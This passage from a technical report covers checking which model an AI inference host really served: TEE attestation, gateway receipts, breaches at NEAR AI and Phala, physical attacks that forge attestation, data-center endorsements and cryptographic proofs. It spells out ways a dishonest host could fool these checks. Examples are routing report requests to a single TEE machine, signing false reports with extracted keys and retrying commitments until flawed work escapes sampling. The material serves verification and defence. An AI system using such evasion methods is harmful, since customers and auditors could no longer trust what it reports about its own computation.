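The host may also pass the request on to another company. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that Novita, one of the hosts on OpenRouter, admitted to a routing mistake that sent some requests for MiniMax models to the Chinese developer's own API from May 28 to November 11, 2026. If an attested gateway had handled those requests, it would have correctly recorded that it called Novita, and the customer would not have learned that the answers came from MiniMax's servers. The model may well have been the right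 one, since MiniMax developed it, but it ran on machines the customer had not chosen.

An outside test can sometimes reveal this kind of forwarding. Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million requests to AI hosts, each containing a unique secret link or login, and watched for their use. The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* reports that a connection in Singapore repeatedly opened links two to three days after Dragos had sent them through different hosts. This happened only when the hosts had forwarded the requests to MiniMax's cloud, not when they ran its models themselves. MiniMax said that its security system opened some links automatically to check for threats. An auditor can use the same method to check where a request ends up, but an unopened link proves little because most recipients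 have no reason to open it.

A gateway can provide stronger evidence if the model's host also attests. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a service where the customer's encrypted connection ends inside the gateway's TEE. For models that Phala hosts, a second encrypted connection runs from there to the model's own TEE, and each connection uses a key tied to an attestation report. Every answer comes with a signed receipt and a reference to the session with the model's server. For models hosted by other companies, such as Tinfoil or Chutes, the second connection relies on evidence from those companies. To verify which model answered, the customer needs a hash of the weights in the host's evidence and an expected hash to compare it with, obtained from a source other than the gateway.

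### Answers without evidence

An API that offers attestation may provide it for only some requests. The gateway company OLLM (2025) announced that customers could reach Phala's attested models "alongside other providers" through a single API. Requests to the Phala models come with a proof from the TEE, but in the announcement OLLM promised no such proof for the other providers' models.

A similar gap can exist among the machines serving a single model. NEAR AI, which hosts models in TEEs, lets developers request an attestation report by model name. In general, a report fetched separately from an answer describes the machine that produced the report, which may not be the one that produced the answer. If a dishonest host ran ten machines under one model name and only one was a TEE, it could send every report request to that machine and most customer questions to the other nine. Prime Intellect's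 intruder replaced one deployment behind an endpoint, so a report from any other deployment behind it would not have revealed the swap.

Customers can close this gap by requiring evidence tied to each answer, such as a receipt signed with an attested key. Their software then has to reject answers without valid evidence. If it only logs a warning, a host can serve the substitute whenever it likes and pass off the failed check as a network fault. Phala's API returns a receipt number even to programs that never verify anything, so the existence of receipts doesn't show that anyone has checked them.

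With this rule in place, a customer doesn't need the sampling calculations that tests on answers require, because even if a host swaps the model for only one request in a thousand, the customer rejects that answer.

Wang and Tian note that the gateway's operator can withhold a signed record, and that their protocol doesn't guarantee a complete log. The customer can see that a record is missing, but an auditor who later works from the operator's archive sees only the records the operator kept. The TEE could number its records to make gaps visible, but the operator could restart it to begin a new series, so the auditor would also need an account of every restart.

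### Flaws in the measured software

On November 8, 2026, an attacker was able to run code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. In its incident report, NEAR AI (2026) traced the break-in to a flaw in SGLang, its serving software. The attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached other systems, downloaded account details for about 100 users and gained access to 18 software agents on an older deployment outside the TEE. NEAR AI explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the software inside the TEE.

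NEAR AI reported exposed data, and nothing in its account suggests that the attacker changed any answers, so the consequences for model identity are an inference. A measurement records the software when the machine loads it. If an attacker later takes over the running program, the measurement stays the same, and the chip would go on signing reports that match the published version of SGLang. Code that can read requests inside the server might also be able to load other weights, or forward prompts to another model and return its replies. The customer would receive those replies over the attested connection, along with the hash of the original weights, which had not produced them. How far an attacker could get would depend on the design, such as whether the signing key sat in a separate protected program.

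An auditor also has to consider the host a possible attacker. The host can send requests to its own server like any customer, so a flaw that outsiders can exploit remotely may also let the host into its own TEE. The host could deliberately keep running the flawed version, because the chip signs reports for both old and new software.

Phala disclosed a separate intrusion in the same month. According to ENTER.CO, on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8, an attacker compromised a server that handled OpenRouter requests for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731. The attacker took application credentials from the affected virtual machines. IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* gives the same dates. Neither account establishes whether the server was running in a TEE. Phala's product page for the model labels it "GPU TEE" and lists an attested connection to the model's server among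 the available evidence, but that marketing doesn't establish whether the compromised server was running in one.

If the server was attested, the incident resembles the one at NEAR AI, and valid reports may have accompanied answers from a compromised machine. If it wasn't attested, requests for a model that Phala advertises as attested went to an unprotected server. Checking the evidence for each answer should have revealed the problem, but these requests came through OpenRouter, so customers would have depended on OpenRouter to check the evidence or pass it on. As at NEAR AI, the reported harm was to data, and neither account suggests that the attacker replaced the model.

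An earlier attack on Phala went through its management system. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes a bug in its cloud API that let an attacker edit other customers' virtual machines. On May 31 and June 1, 2026, the attacker replaced the script that runs as each machine starts, just before the customer's own software. Saving the change restarted the machine, and the new script copied the customer's secrets to the attacker's server. This happened on roughly 100 machines, and a customer reported it before Phala's monitoring detected it.

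Phala reported that the TEE hardware and the attestation chain were unaffected. The TEEs isolated the machines from the server's owner as designed, while running a script that an intruder had supplied. If the machines measured that script, a customer who compared their new reports with the old hashes would have noticed a mismatch. If they didn't, the attestation didn't cover the script. The post-mortem doesn't specify whether they measured it. An intruder with the same kind of access to a model server could change which weights it loads at startup.

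Reproducible builds don't prevent attacks like the one on NEAR AI. NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and deployment settings of its confidential service, so even during the break-in an outsider could have correctly confirmed that the server had loaded the expected version of SGLang. Publishing the code does let independent researchers look for flaws, and lets customers check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the version they have been using.

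Once someone finds a flaw, customers have to stop accepting the flawed version's measurement. In Wang and Tian's design, the customer controls the list of accepted versions, so a host can't bring back a version the customer has removed. But a customer who neglects the list will keep trusting the flawed version, and one who reviews every new build will reject the repaired servers until the review is finished. A server removed from the registry also keeps its keys until it stops running. If an attacker has copied a signing key out of the TEE, signatures made with it will verify until customers reject the key itself. Short-lived keys limit the damage if customers' software checks when they expire.

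## Who must be trusted for the hardware's word to count?

A customer can check the signature on an attestation report, but the signature means little unless the signing key belongs to a genuine chip and nobody has tampered with the machine around it. The chip's manufacturer can vouch that the chip is genuine, but it can't know who has handled the server since it left the factory.

### The vendor's keys and lists

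On an Intel machine, the quoting enclave creates the key that signs reports. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the chain of certificates behind that key. Another Intel enclave certifies it with a second key, derived from secrets inside the processor and from the patch level of its firmware. Intel issues a certificate that ties the public half of this second key to one machine. By following these certificates back to Intel, the customer can confirm that the signing key came from a real Intel processor at a certain patch level.

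Each report also includes security version numbers for the firmware. According to Intel's developer guide, the verifier's software gets current patch-level data and lists of revoked certificates from Intel's services. If a report shows version 4 of a component and Intel's data marks version 5 as the first with an important fix, the software rates the machine as out of date, and the customer decides whether to accept the machine's answers. If Intel learns that a machine's key has leaked, it can revoke the certificate, and that machine's reports will then fail verification for everyone who fetches the new list.

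In December 2025, AMD fixed a flaw in the security processor inside its server chips. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* identifies the single "platform info" bit that makes the firmware repair visible.

NVIDIA burns a private key into fuses in each of its GPUs and says it destroys every other copy during manufacturing. The virtual machine checks the GPU's certificate against NVIDIA's certificate authority and a revocation list, normally through NVIDIA's online attestation service. An offline verifier may be using an old revocation list.

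The vendor also decides what counts as a healthy chip. NVIDIA warned that some genuine Hopper GPUs could fail attestation with certain driver versions because it had permanently disabled faulty memory channels, which changed the chips' measurements. An auditor who treated every failed report as fraud could have accused an honest host.

Customers therefore have to trust these companies to guard their root keys, certify only real chips and keep their lists accurate. None of them has an obvious reason to help a host pass off a 4-bit Llama as a 16-bit one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, raises the possibility that a government could force a vendor to hand over keys, but calls it speculative. Undiscovered flaws are a more ordinary worry. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of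 NVIDIA's confidential mode, describes the system as proprietary and "difficult to inspect", so outsiders depend heavily on NVIDIA to find and fix its mistakes.

### What the chip makers don't promise

Confidential computing suits a customer such as a bank that runs its own software on a cloud company's servers. The bank worries about attacks from the cloud's administrators, a hacked hypervisor and other tenants, all of which would come through software.

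In a model-identity audit, the suspect is the host itself, and if it also owns the building, it can open the server.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported that someone with physical access to a server could obtain keys that let false attestation reports pass. On AMD machines, they obtained keys that software inside the protected memory was using, which on an attested model server could include the key that signs its answers. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying the attack also breaks GPU attestation, because NVIDIA's system relies on the CPU's TEE. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

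A host with such a key could run the 4-bit copy on an ordinary server and sign a report containing the hash of the 16-bit weights. The certificates would lead back to Intel, the measurements would match, and the report would include the customer's nonce. The firmware check wouldn't catch the fraud, since the researchers' false report passed at Intel's highest rating, "UpToDate", according to the forum post. Revocation wouldn't help either if Intel didn't know about the leak.

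Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD takes the same view. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no mitigations. (The flaw that AMD fixed that December also required physical access. AMD fixed it as an extra precaution, although it too was outside what SEV-SNP promises to stop.)

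*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an NVIDIA white paper, puts "basic physical attacks" within scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" outside it. Its goals include preventing devices attached to the server's memory connections from leaking data. But it leaves the protection of the virtual machine's memory to the CPU vendor, and both CPU vendors exclude such attacks, so a customer can't rely on NVIDIA's promise for that memory.

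These exclusions are reasonable for the bank. A large cloud provider has little to gain from physically tampering with its own servers and a great deal to lose if caught. A host that substitutes models stands to gain more. Rezabek and colleagues put the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. SemiAnalysis gives prices for 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama 3.3 70B that differ by $0.02 per million tokens, so a host would save $1,000 by serving 50 billion tokens from the 4-bit copy instead of the 8-bit one.

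Firmware updates are unlikely to end the problem. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that a full repair requires new processor hardware and that waiting for it is unrealistic. Several schemes instead try to establish who has custody of the machine.

### Tying a machine to a data center

Attestation reports describe the software a machine runs but not where the machine is. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) uses "Proof of Cloud" to mean any cryptographic evidence that the machine belongs to a known data center operator.

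Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a protocol designed by Rezabek and colleagues, gets this evidence from a trusted platform module (TPM). A TPM is a security component, separate from the CPU's own protections, that records which software a machine started. The cloud company issues a certificate for each of its TPMs. The customer's software sends a nonce and gets back two reports, one with a signature that traces back to Intel and one with a signature that traces back to the cloud company. Both reports must be fresh, and they must agree on the software that both components measured.

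A dishonest operator could run the workload in its own office and present a TPM report from a machine in a real data center. To prevent this, DCEA puts a hash of the TPM's signing key into the CPU's report, so a report from another TPM won't match. It also seals the TPM key to the expected host software, so the key can't be used if the machine starts with anything else.

The full version suits a customer who rents an entire physical server and controls the software beneath the virtual machine. On an ordinary cloud virtual machine, the cloud company both simulates the TPM in software and certifies it, so the link depends on that company's honesty. Rezabek and colleagues accept this because they treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They built a prototype on Google Cloud with Intel processors. AMD's design lacks some of the registers the protocol needs.

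Intel's own proposal, Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), is simpler. Each machine has an identifier that appears in its attestation evidence. The owner signs a statement that the identifier belongs to it, and the customer's software looks for a match. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) stresses that these statements are signed by platform owners, such as cloud companies or fleet managers, "not by Intel". The verifier passes the owner's name on to the customer without judging whether that owner deserves trust.

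An endorsement can also go out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a colluding operator that moves an endorsed server out of its data center. The server keeps producing valid evidence until the endorsement expires or the operator updates its records. Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years, but Bronk and colleagues recommend a shorter one. Resetting the machine gives it a new identifier, which makes old endorsements useless, but a cheating operator wouldn't reset it.

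According to Flashbots, a blockchain research company, a verifier can take the processor's identifier from an Intel report and look it up in Google's public registry to check whether the machine belongs to Google.

### An organization signs for its machines

TEE Anchor lets any organization issue this kind of endorsement for several makes of chip. Sakurai, who works at the Japanese company Acompany, uses the identifier that Intel, AMD and Arm designs each give to a processor. An administrator checks the vendor's signature on the evidence containing the identifier, copies the identifier into a new certificate and signs the certificate under the organization's own root key. The scheme uses the identifier rather than the chip's signing key because signing keys change with every firmware update.

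A customer's software first verifies the attestation report as usual, then checks the organization's certificate and confirms that both contain the same machine identifier. If an attacker copies a bank's published certificate and presents it with a report from a machine in a garage, the identifiers won't match. This is true even if the attacker has stolen the garage machine's signing key, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to the machine's identifier. When the organization sells a server or suspects tampering, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the vendor.

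The extra check added about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel machines. A TPM report takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds, but either delay would rarely affect a model server that attests its key once and then signs answers in software. The tests used an emulator for Arm, whose hardware was not yet on sale.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads the endorsement across several organizations. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a public registry that links hardware identifiers to verified facilities and that no member can change alone. Members check machines through audits and site visits. Sakurai notes that registration requires burdensome steps, including physical witnessing and a majority vote.

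All these schemes have the same limit. Let $E$ be the set of machines that an organization endorses and $A$ the set of machines that the suspect can physically reach. The endorsement protects the auditor against physical tampering only if

$$E \cap A = \varnothing,$$

meaning that no machine is in both sets. If the audited provider owns the data center, every machine in $E$ is also in $A$. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the endorsing organization's own machines.

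| Scheme | Evidence added to the chip's report | Who issues it | If the audited provider owns the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | a TPM report | the cloud company | the provider certifies its own TPMs |
| POE | a statement of who owns the machine | the owner or a cloud company | the provider names itself |
| Google's registry | a lookup of the processor's identifier | Google | Google confirms that the machine is Google's |
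| TEE Anchor | a certificate for the processor's identifier | any organization | the provider signs for its own machines |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | a registry entry for the machine and its location | several members jointly | members confirm that the machine is in the suspect's building |

### Three auditors

The schemes work best for an auditor of a start-up that rents its servers from a large cloud. Suppose the start-up sells Llama 3.3 70B and keeps one server in its office to produce false reports. Those reports would contain the office server's identifier, which isn't in the cloud's records. The start-up can't open the cloud's machines. The auditor still has to trust the chip makers, the cloud's physical security and its inventory, and has to hope that the measured software has no flaw the start-up can exploit. But the cloud earns little or nothing if the start-up swaps in another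 model. The cloud is less neutral if it sells the same model itself, as Microsoft's Azure does with OpenAI's.

The same evidence is much weaker when a reseller runs models on its own machines. The reseller has physical access to every server, and if it is as anonymous as most of the shadow API operators, it has little reputation to lose. Its own TEE Anchor certificate would show only that it claims the machines as its own. A commercial data center that houses the servers could endorse them, but this would help only if the reseller's staff couldn't open them unsupervised. The decentralized network that Patidar and colleagues describe has the same problem, because anonymous owners keep the machines that receive the disk keys. For an open-weight model, an auditor can reasonably ask the reseller to move to a cloud that endorses its own hardware. If the reseller only forwards requests to a developer,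 a receipt signed by that developer is better evidence than any from the reseller's hardware.

The hardest case is a developer that owns its data centers. Google, for example, builds models, runs a cloud and maintains the registry that confirms which machines are its own. A match in that registry helps an auditor check a start-up that uses Google Cloud, but it is nearly worthless for checking Google itself. Apple's private cloud is similar, since Apple controls the hardware from manufacture to operation. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that this arrangement doesn't allow independent third-party verification.

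Attestation would still make cheating harder for such a developer. According to the forum post, physically tampering with hardware in a large data center requires several people to know about it, and any of them might talk. That argument applies less to the owner than to an intruder, because the owner doesn't have to get past guards and could assign the work to a few trusted employees. With a closed-weight model, the developer supplies the expected hash, so it could more easily cheat by giving the hash of a different model. Physical tampering matters more when a developer serves an open-weight model, because anyone can compute the correct hash.

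An outside organization could help by taking custody of some of the machines. TEE Anchor would let an auditing firm endorse servers in a locked area of the developer's building and revoke the endorsements if anyone opened that area without the firm. No developer is known to have agreed to this, and guarding all of a developer's servers would be expensive. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof of the computation, which needs no trusted chip.

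Many of the largest developers' models also run on chips that NVIDIA's reports don't cover. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. That leaves out older NVIDIA GPUs and the accelerators that Google and Amazon design, which run some of Anthropic's models. A CPU report can cover the program that sends weights to such an accelerator, but without evidence from the accelerator, an auditor can't confirm which weights it used. If the accelerator signs reports, the auditor has to trust its designer's keys. For a Gemini model on Google's accelerators in Google's buildings, Google would be vouching for the chip, its location and the expected hash.

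## Can a provider prove its computation without trusted hardware?

An auditor who doesn't trust a chip's signature can check the computation itself. The simplest way is to rerun the model and compare the results, but this requires a copy of the weights. For closed-weight models, researchers are developing cryptographic proofs that the provider produces and anyone can check.

### Running the model again

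Honest hosts rarely reproduce each other's text exactly, so a rerun has to tolerate small rounding differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. The last layer of Llama 3.1 8B outputs 4,096 of these numbers for each token. Once every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest, because rounding disturbs large values least. It computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 positions and values, and sends the coefficients with the answer. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes, whereas the full final activations for 32 tokens would take about 262,000.

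The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model. Checking is much faster than generating because it takes a single pass through the model, while generating takes one pass per token. The verifier then compares the 128 values. Each is a 16-bit number with an exponent, which sets its scale, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The verifier rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also rejects the answer if, among the values whose exponents match, the mantissas differ by more than 10 units on average or 8 at the median.

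| What the host ran | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Declared model on other GPUs | at most 20 |
| Declared model with other code for attention, the step that relates tokens to each other | at most 28 |
| Declared model with a hidden prompt to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Declared model with a hidden prompt to advertise a vitamin supplement | at least 95 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

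The method raised no false alarms and missed no substitutions in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the errors of honest hosts, so a host with unfamiliar hardware could still trigger a false alarm. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit models, and think the method may separate them reliably only when both sides use the same hardware and attention code. For comparison, they list a 3% false alarm rate and a 4.41% missed substitution rate for SVIP, an earlier method that trains a small model to recognize the declared model's activations.

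A host could defeat activation fingerprints by writing the answer with a cheap model, then running the declared model once over the finished text to produce a correct fingerprint. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) argues that having to run the declared model anyway removes the incentive to cheat. But it also notes that a GPU often processes finished text three to five times faster than it generates new text, so the host could still save money.

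The paper's main method, Token-DiFR, checks which tokens the host chose. vLLM and most other servers sample by adding a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each token's score and picking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed. In OpenAI's example, "Hello" had a log-probability of −0.317 and "Hi" had −1.319. If the seed produces 0.2 for "Hello" and 1.5 for "Hi", the totals at a temperature of 1 are −0.117 and 0.181, so the server picks "Hi". A verifier with the same weights, prompt and seed will get nearly the same totals. If the host returned "Hello" instead, the verifier would record a gap of 0.298. It averages these gaps over many tokens.

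In tests of Token-DiFR, more than 98% of tokens from honest hosts exactly matched the verifier's choice. The method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's working memory of a conversation at 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Text from a cheap model would mostly fail the test because its token choices wouldn't fit the seed. At a temperature of 0, choosing tokens involves no randomness and needs no seed, so an auditor can already use the method on any host of an open-weight model.

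A customer of a closed-weight model can't use these checks, because the verifier needs the weights, the full prompt including the provider's hidden instructions, and usually the seed, all of which the provider keeps private. The checks work best among parties who share a model. For example, *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a reasoning model with the help of strangers' computers. Validators use TOPLOC to check randomly chosen batches of the strangers' work up to 100 times faster than the strangers produced it. A stranger whose batch fails loses the reward and pays a penalty.

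With refereed re-execution, the customer doesn't have to run the model. Several hosts answer the same request, and if they disagree, they find the first step where their computations differ. A referee then recomputes only that step. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that Verde, a 2025 protocol of this type, needs at least one honest host in the group. The hosts also have to produce bit-for-bit identical results, and the software that ensures this slows inference on a single GPU by 58 to 98%. If only one company sells a model, there is no second host to compare it with.

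### Committing to the activations

A host can also commit to its activations and let the customer check parts of them later. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheme for customers without a GPU. The host turns each layer's activations into a polynomial in several variables and publishes a commitment to it. The customer asks for the polynomial's values at certain points, concentrating on the layers that matter most to the output, and checks them against the commitment. For LLaMA2, the scheme added 0.97% to the host's running time, and the customer's checks took 0.12% of the inference time.

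These checks show that the host hasn't changed its activations since committing to them. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that they "do not establish provenance", so a host could commit to the activations of the wrong model. The scheme also relies on a trusted party to generate its public parameters and publish the model, so it can't be used for models with closed weights.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check both inference and fine-tuning of closed-weight models. The provider runs the job on ordinary GPUs, hashes the model's internal state at the boundaries between blocks of layers, and sends the customer the hashes. The customer later picks some blocks at random, and a TEE on the provider's side recomputes them and checks the results against the hashes. Jin and colleagues report low overhead during training and modest overhead for verification.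 Because the TEE handles one block at a time, an ordinary CPU TEE can check a model much larger than its memory. But the customer must again trust hardware that the provider may be able to tamper with, and must rely on the provider for the hash of the original model.

### What a cryptographic proof contains

A cryptographic proof of inference does without both the chip and the customer's copy of the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment $C_W$ to its weights $W$. For each answer $y$, it then proves the statement, given by Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, that

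$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $F$ is the model's computation, $x$ the prompt and $r$ a random seed that the provider did not choose.

Checking a proof is far cheaper than repeating the computation because there are quick tests for the most expensive operation, matrix multiplication. Suppose a host claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

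The verifier picks a random vector, such as (1, 3), and multiplies it by the second matrix to get (23, 31). Multiplying that by the first matrix gives (85, 193). The claimed product times (1, 3) gives the same result, so the claim passes. If the host had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 196 and the test would have failed. For two matrices with $n$ rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about $n^3$ steps and this test takes about $n^2$. When the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong product almost never passes.

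With closed weights, the verifier can't do this arithmetic itself, so the provider commits to the weights and all the intermediate results and proves that these values pass tests of this kind. For steps other than multiplication, it typically proves that each result appears in a fixed table. The random numbers have to be generated after the provider commits, or it could choose false results that pass the tests. In most systems, the provider computes the random numbers as a hash of its commitments, which avoids a live exchange with the verifier.

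A zero-knowledge proof shows the customer that the committed weights produced the answer to this prompt and reveals nothing else about those weights. Some systems omit the zero-knowledge property to save work. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the weights, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model. He therefore recommends his system only for open-weight models.

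### Why earlier systems proved a stand-in

These proofs work with whole numbers, but most services run models in floating point, with rounding that varies from host to host. Earlier systems therefore replaced the model with an integer version and proved that version's computation.

The replacement isn't exact. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, agreed with the 16-bit original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Lim and Yong (2026) measured about 85% agreement for a model with 1.1 billion weights in *Seal, Then Sample*. The effect on benchmark scores can be small. For two Qwen3 models, Solberg's integer versions scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K.

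A host that uses such a system has to serve the integer version, or the proof won't apply to the answer the customer received. If the host advertises the 16-bit model, the proof can be valid even though the served configuration differs from the declared one. Lim and Yong similarly note that a proof about the integer version is not evidence of an earlier floating-point run.

The other obstacle has been the time proofs take. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 986 seconds to commit and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through Llama 2 13B. Ong and colleagues calculated that, at one pass per token, the commitments alone for a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days. Newer systems prove a whole text in one pass. The figures below come from different hardware.

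| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | one pass | 986 s + 803 s | yes |
| Lim and Yong | Llama 2 70B | 5 of 163 parts of one pass, with at most 8 tokens | 1,259 s | no |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | no |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 220 s | yes |

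Solberg reports that proofs from Anthropic's FlashProve check only one token by default, the one that follows each text. His own proofs cover every generated token, but they take 41 to 50 times as long as generating the answer and cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Serving the same number of tokens would cost less than a tenth of a cent at the $0.20 per million tokens that SemiAnalysis estimates for an 8-bit Llama 3.3 70B.

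Lim and Yong reduce the work by proving only a random sample of the computation. In their test on Llama 2 70B, they always proved the parts at each end and picked three of the other 161 at random. A single false part among those 161 would escape detection 98% of the time. If the sample depends only on the provider's own commitments, the provider can also cheat by altering a commitment, seeing which parts come up, and repeating until the false part isn't among them. On a small model, each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds.

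### Sampling the computation that served the customer

Song's FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, also proves a random sample, but it samples from the floating-point computation that produced the answer. Song is an independent researcher, and FlashProve-Next is separate from Anthropic's FlashProve.

The provider first publishes `model_id`, a hash that commits it to the hidden system prompt, the secret key used for sampling, and the weights in the format its servers load. A one-time setup proof shows that the commitment is well formed, for instance that each weight is a valid number in the committed format. For Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with about 600 million weights, this proof took about an hour of GPU time.

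The servers then answer customers in their usual number format, in batches and with random sampling. Software hooks record the inputs and outputs of every matrix multiplication. When an answer is complete, a background program hashes the record into a single value, which commits the provider to that record. In tests on Qwen3-4B, recording reduced the server's speed by 1 to 13%, depending on load.

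A further hash, covering the request, the visible answer and the committed record, selects the blocks of computation to check. For each block, the proof shows that the recorded output matches the exact result for the recorded inputs, within the error bounds published for each operation. For example, storing a number in the common 16-bit format can change it by up to about 0.4%, so an exact result of 3 could become anything from about 2.988 to 3.012. Because every check starts from the server's recorded inputs, honest rounding errors can't build up from one block to the next.

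In Song's experiments on Qwen3-0.6B, using 4-bit weights typically made the largest error in a failing block hundreds of times the allowed error. With simulated 8-bit weights, it was at least 55 times the allowed error. By contrast, the tests on sampled text described earlier almost never caught an 8-bit copy. Across five models, 3.8 million checks of honest computation produced no false rejections.

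Song also tested an attack in which the provider skips every other layer and records zeros as the inputs. Any matrix times zero is exactly zero, so nearly all the checks on the skipped work pass. The attack saved 38% of the computation, and only about 0.01% of the computation failed the checks. Song countered it by counting a block as bad if any of several blocks it depends on is bad, which raised the failing share to 98.7%.

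### 105 random checks

As with probes that a provider can't recognize, $k$ random checks all miss a bad share $s$ of the work with probability $(1-s)^k$. Half-bad work escapes one check half the time and 105 checks with probability $2^{-105}$. The number is so large because the provider can retry in private. Adding a new random value to its record changes the hash and so selects different blocks. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts over the lifetime of the service, which gives

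$$2^{64}\times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41},$$

and sets a limit of $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion, on the total chance of a false proof. With 104 checks, sampling alone would use up the entire limit and leave no room for other sources of error.

The system draws 105 checks from each of three pools, 315 in total. The pools cover reading the prompt, generating the answer, and choosing each token. With a single pool, a provider could use a cheaper model to generate a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt, and only about 5% of the computation would be wrong. The token checks also catch a provider that writes the answer with a cheaper model and then runs the declared model over it, because most of the tokens wouldn't follow from the committed key.

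By default, the system guarantees only that less than half of each pool is bad. Song says that a provider may skip just under half of the committed cost, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every answer "and still be accepted". The random checks themselves are stricter than this, because every sampled block has to pass. The practical limit depends on how often the provider can retry:

| Bad share of the work | Chance that 105 checks miss it | Average attempts needed to get past them |
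|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.46% | about 220 |
| 10% | 0.0016% | about 64,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 15 billion | 15 billion |
| 50% | $2^{-105}$ | $4\times10^{31}$ |

If each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, as in Lim and Yong's experiment, a provider with 10% bad work could get past the checks in about 13 minutes on one computer. With 20% bad work, it would take about six years on one computer, or about a day on 2,000. An accepted proof is therefore weak evidence against small amounts of bad work.

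Song chose the default threshold to catch cruder cheating. In his tests, answering with a smaller model or with 4-bit weights made all of the computation bad. A provider that wants a stronger guarantee can lower the threshold to 10%, but this takes 691 checks per pool and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. An auditor can also prevent retrying by collecting the provider's commitment before revealing a random seed that determines the sample. The default threshold then needs 51 checks per pool.

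Some shortcuts fall outside the guarantee. A provider could zero out the model's internal record of a prompt in the layers above an early one. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. He considers this shortcut too exotic to cover. With long texts, a provider could also ignore the parts that least influence each token. For 32,000 tokens, this could save 33 to 37% of the computation without exceeding the allowed error, if the provider knew exactly which parts to ignore.

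### From a small model to a large one

Song's fastest full proof for Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds on a GPU, or 570 seconds including preparation, which is roughly 100 times the 5.5 seconds it took to generate the answer. This proof used the auditor's seed and 51 checks per pool. The complete 315-check version took about 3,900 seconds with an earlier program on a smaller GPU.

Verifying the 450-second proof took 10.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song also reports a verification time of 10 milliseconds, but that was for a tiny test case with 64 rows, checked with a faster program that can't yet check the proof of a full answer.

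Song suggests that providers commit to every answer but prove at most 1% of them, which would still roughly double the total computation. A provider wouldn't know in advance which answers it would have to prove, so it would probably be caught if it swapped the model on many requests.

Qwen3-0.6B has less than a hundredth as many weights as Llama 3.3 70B. Song also proved answers from Qwen3-4B, but with only a handful of checks. He tested one component of the system on a model with 30 billion weights, but that component revealed parts of the weights and didn't tie the result to the answer served. He lists making full proofs practical for models of that size as an open task.

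The security analysis is also incomplete. The proof assistant Lean has verified the main argument that a false proof is very unlikely under stated cryptographic assumptions, but nobody has yet formally linked that argument to the code that builds the proofs. The newer, faster version also lacks a full argument that its proofs hide the weights, which is a serious gap for developers of closed-weight models. Hiding the architecture across different types of model is another open problem.

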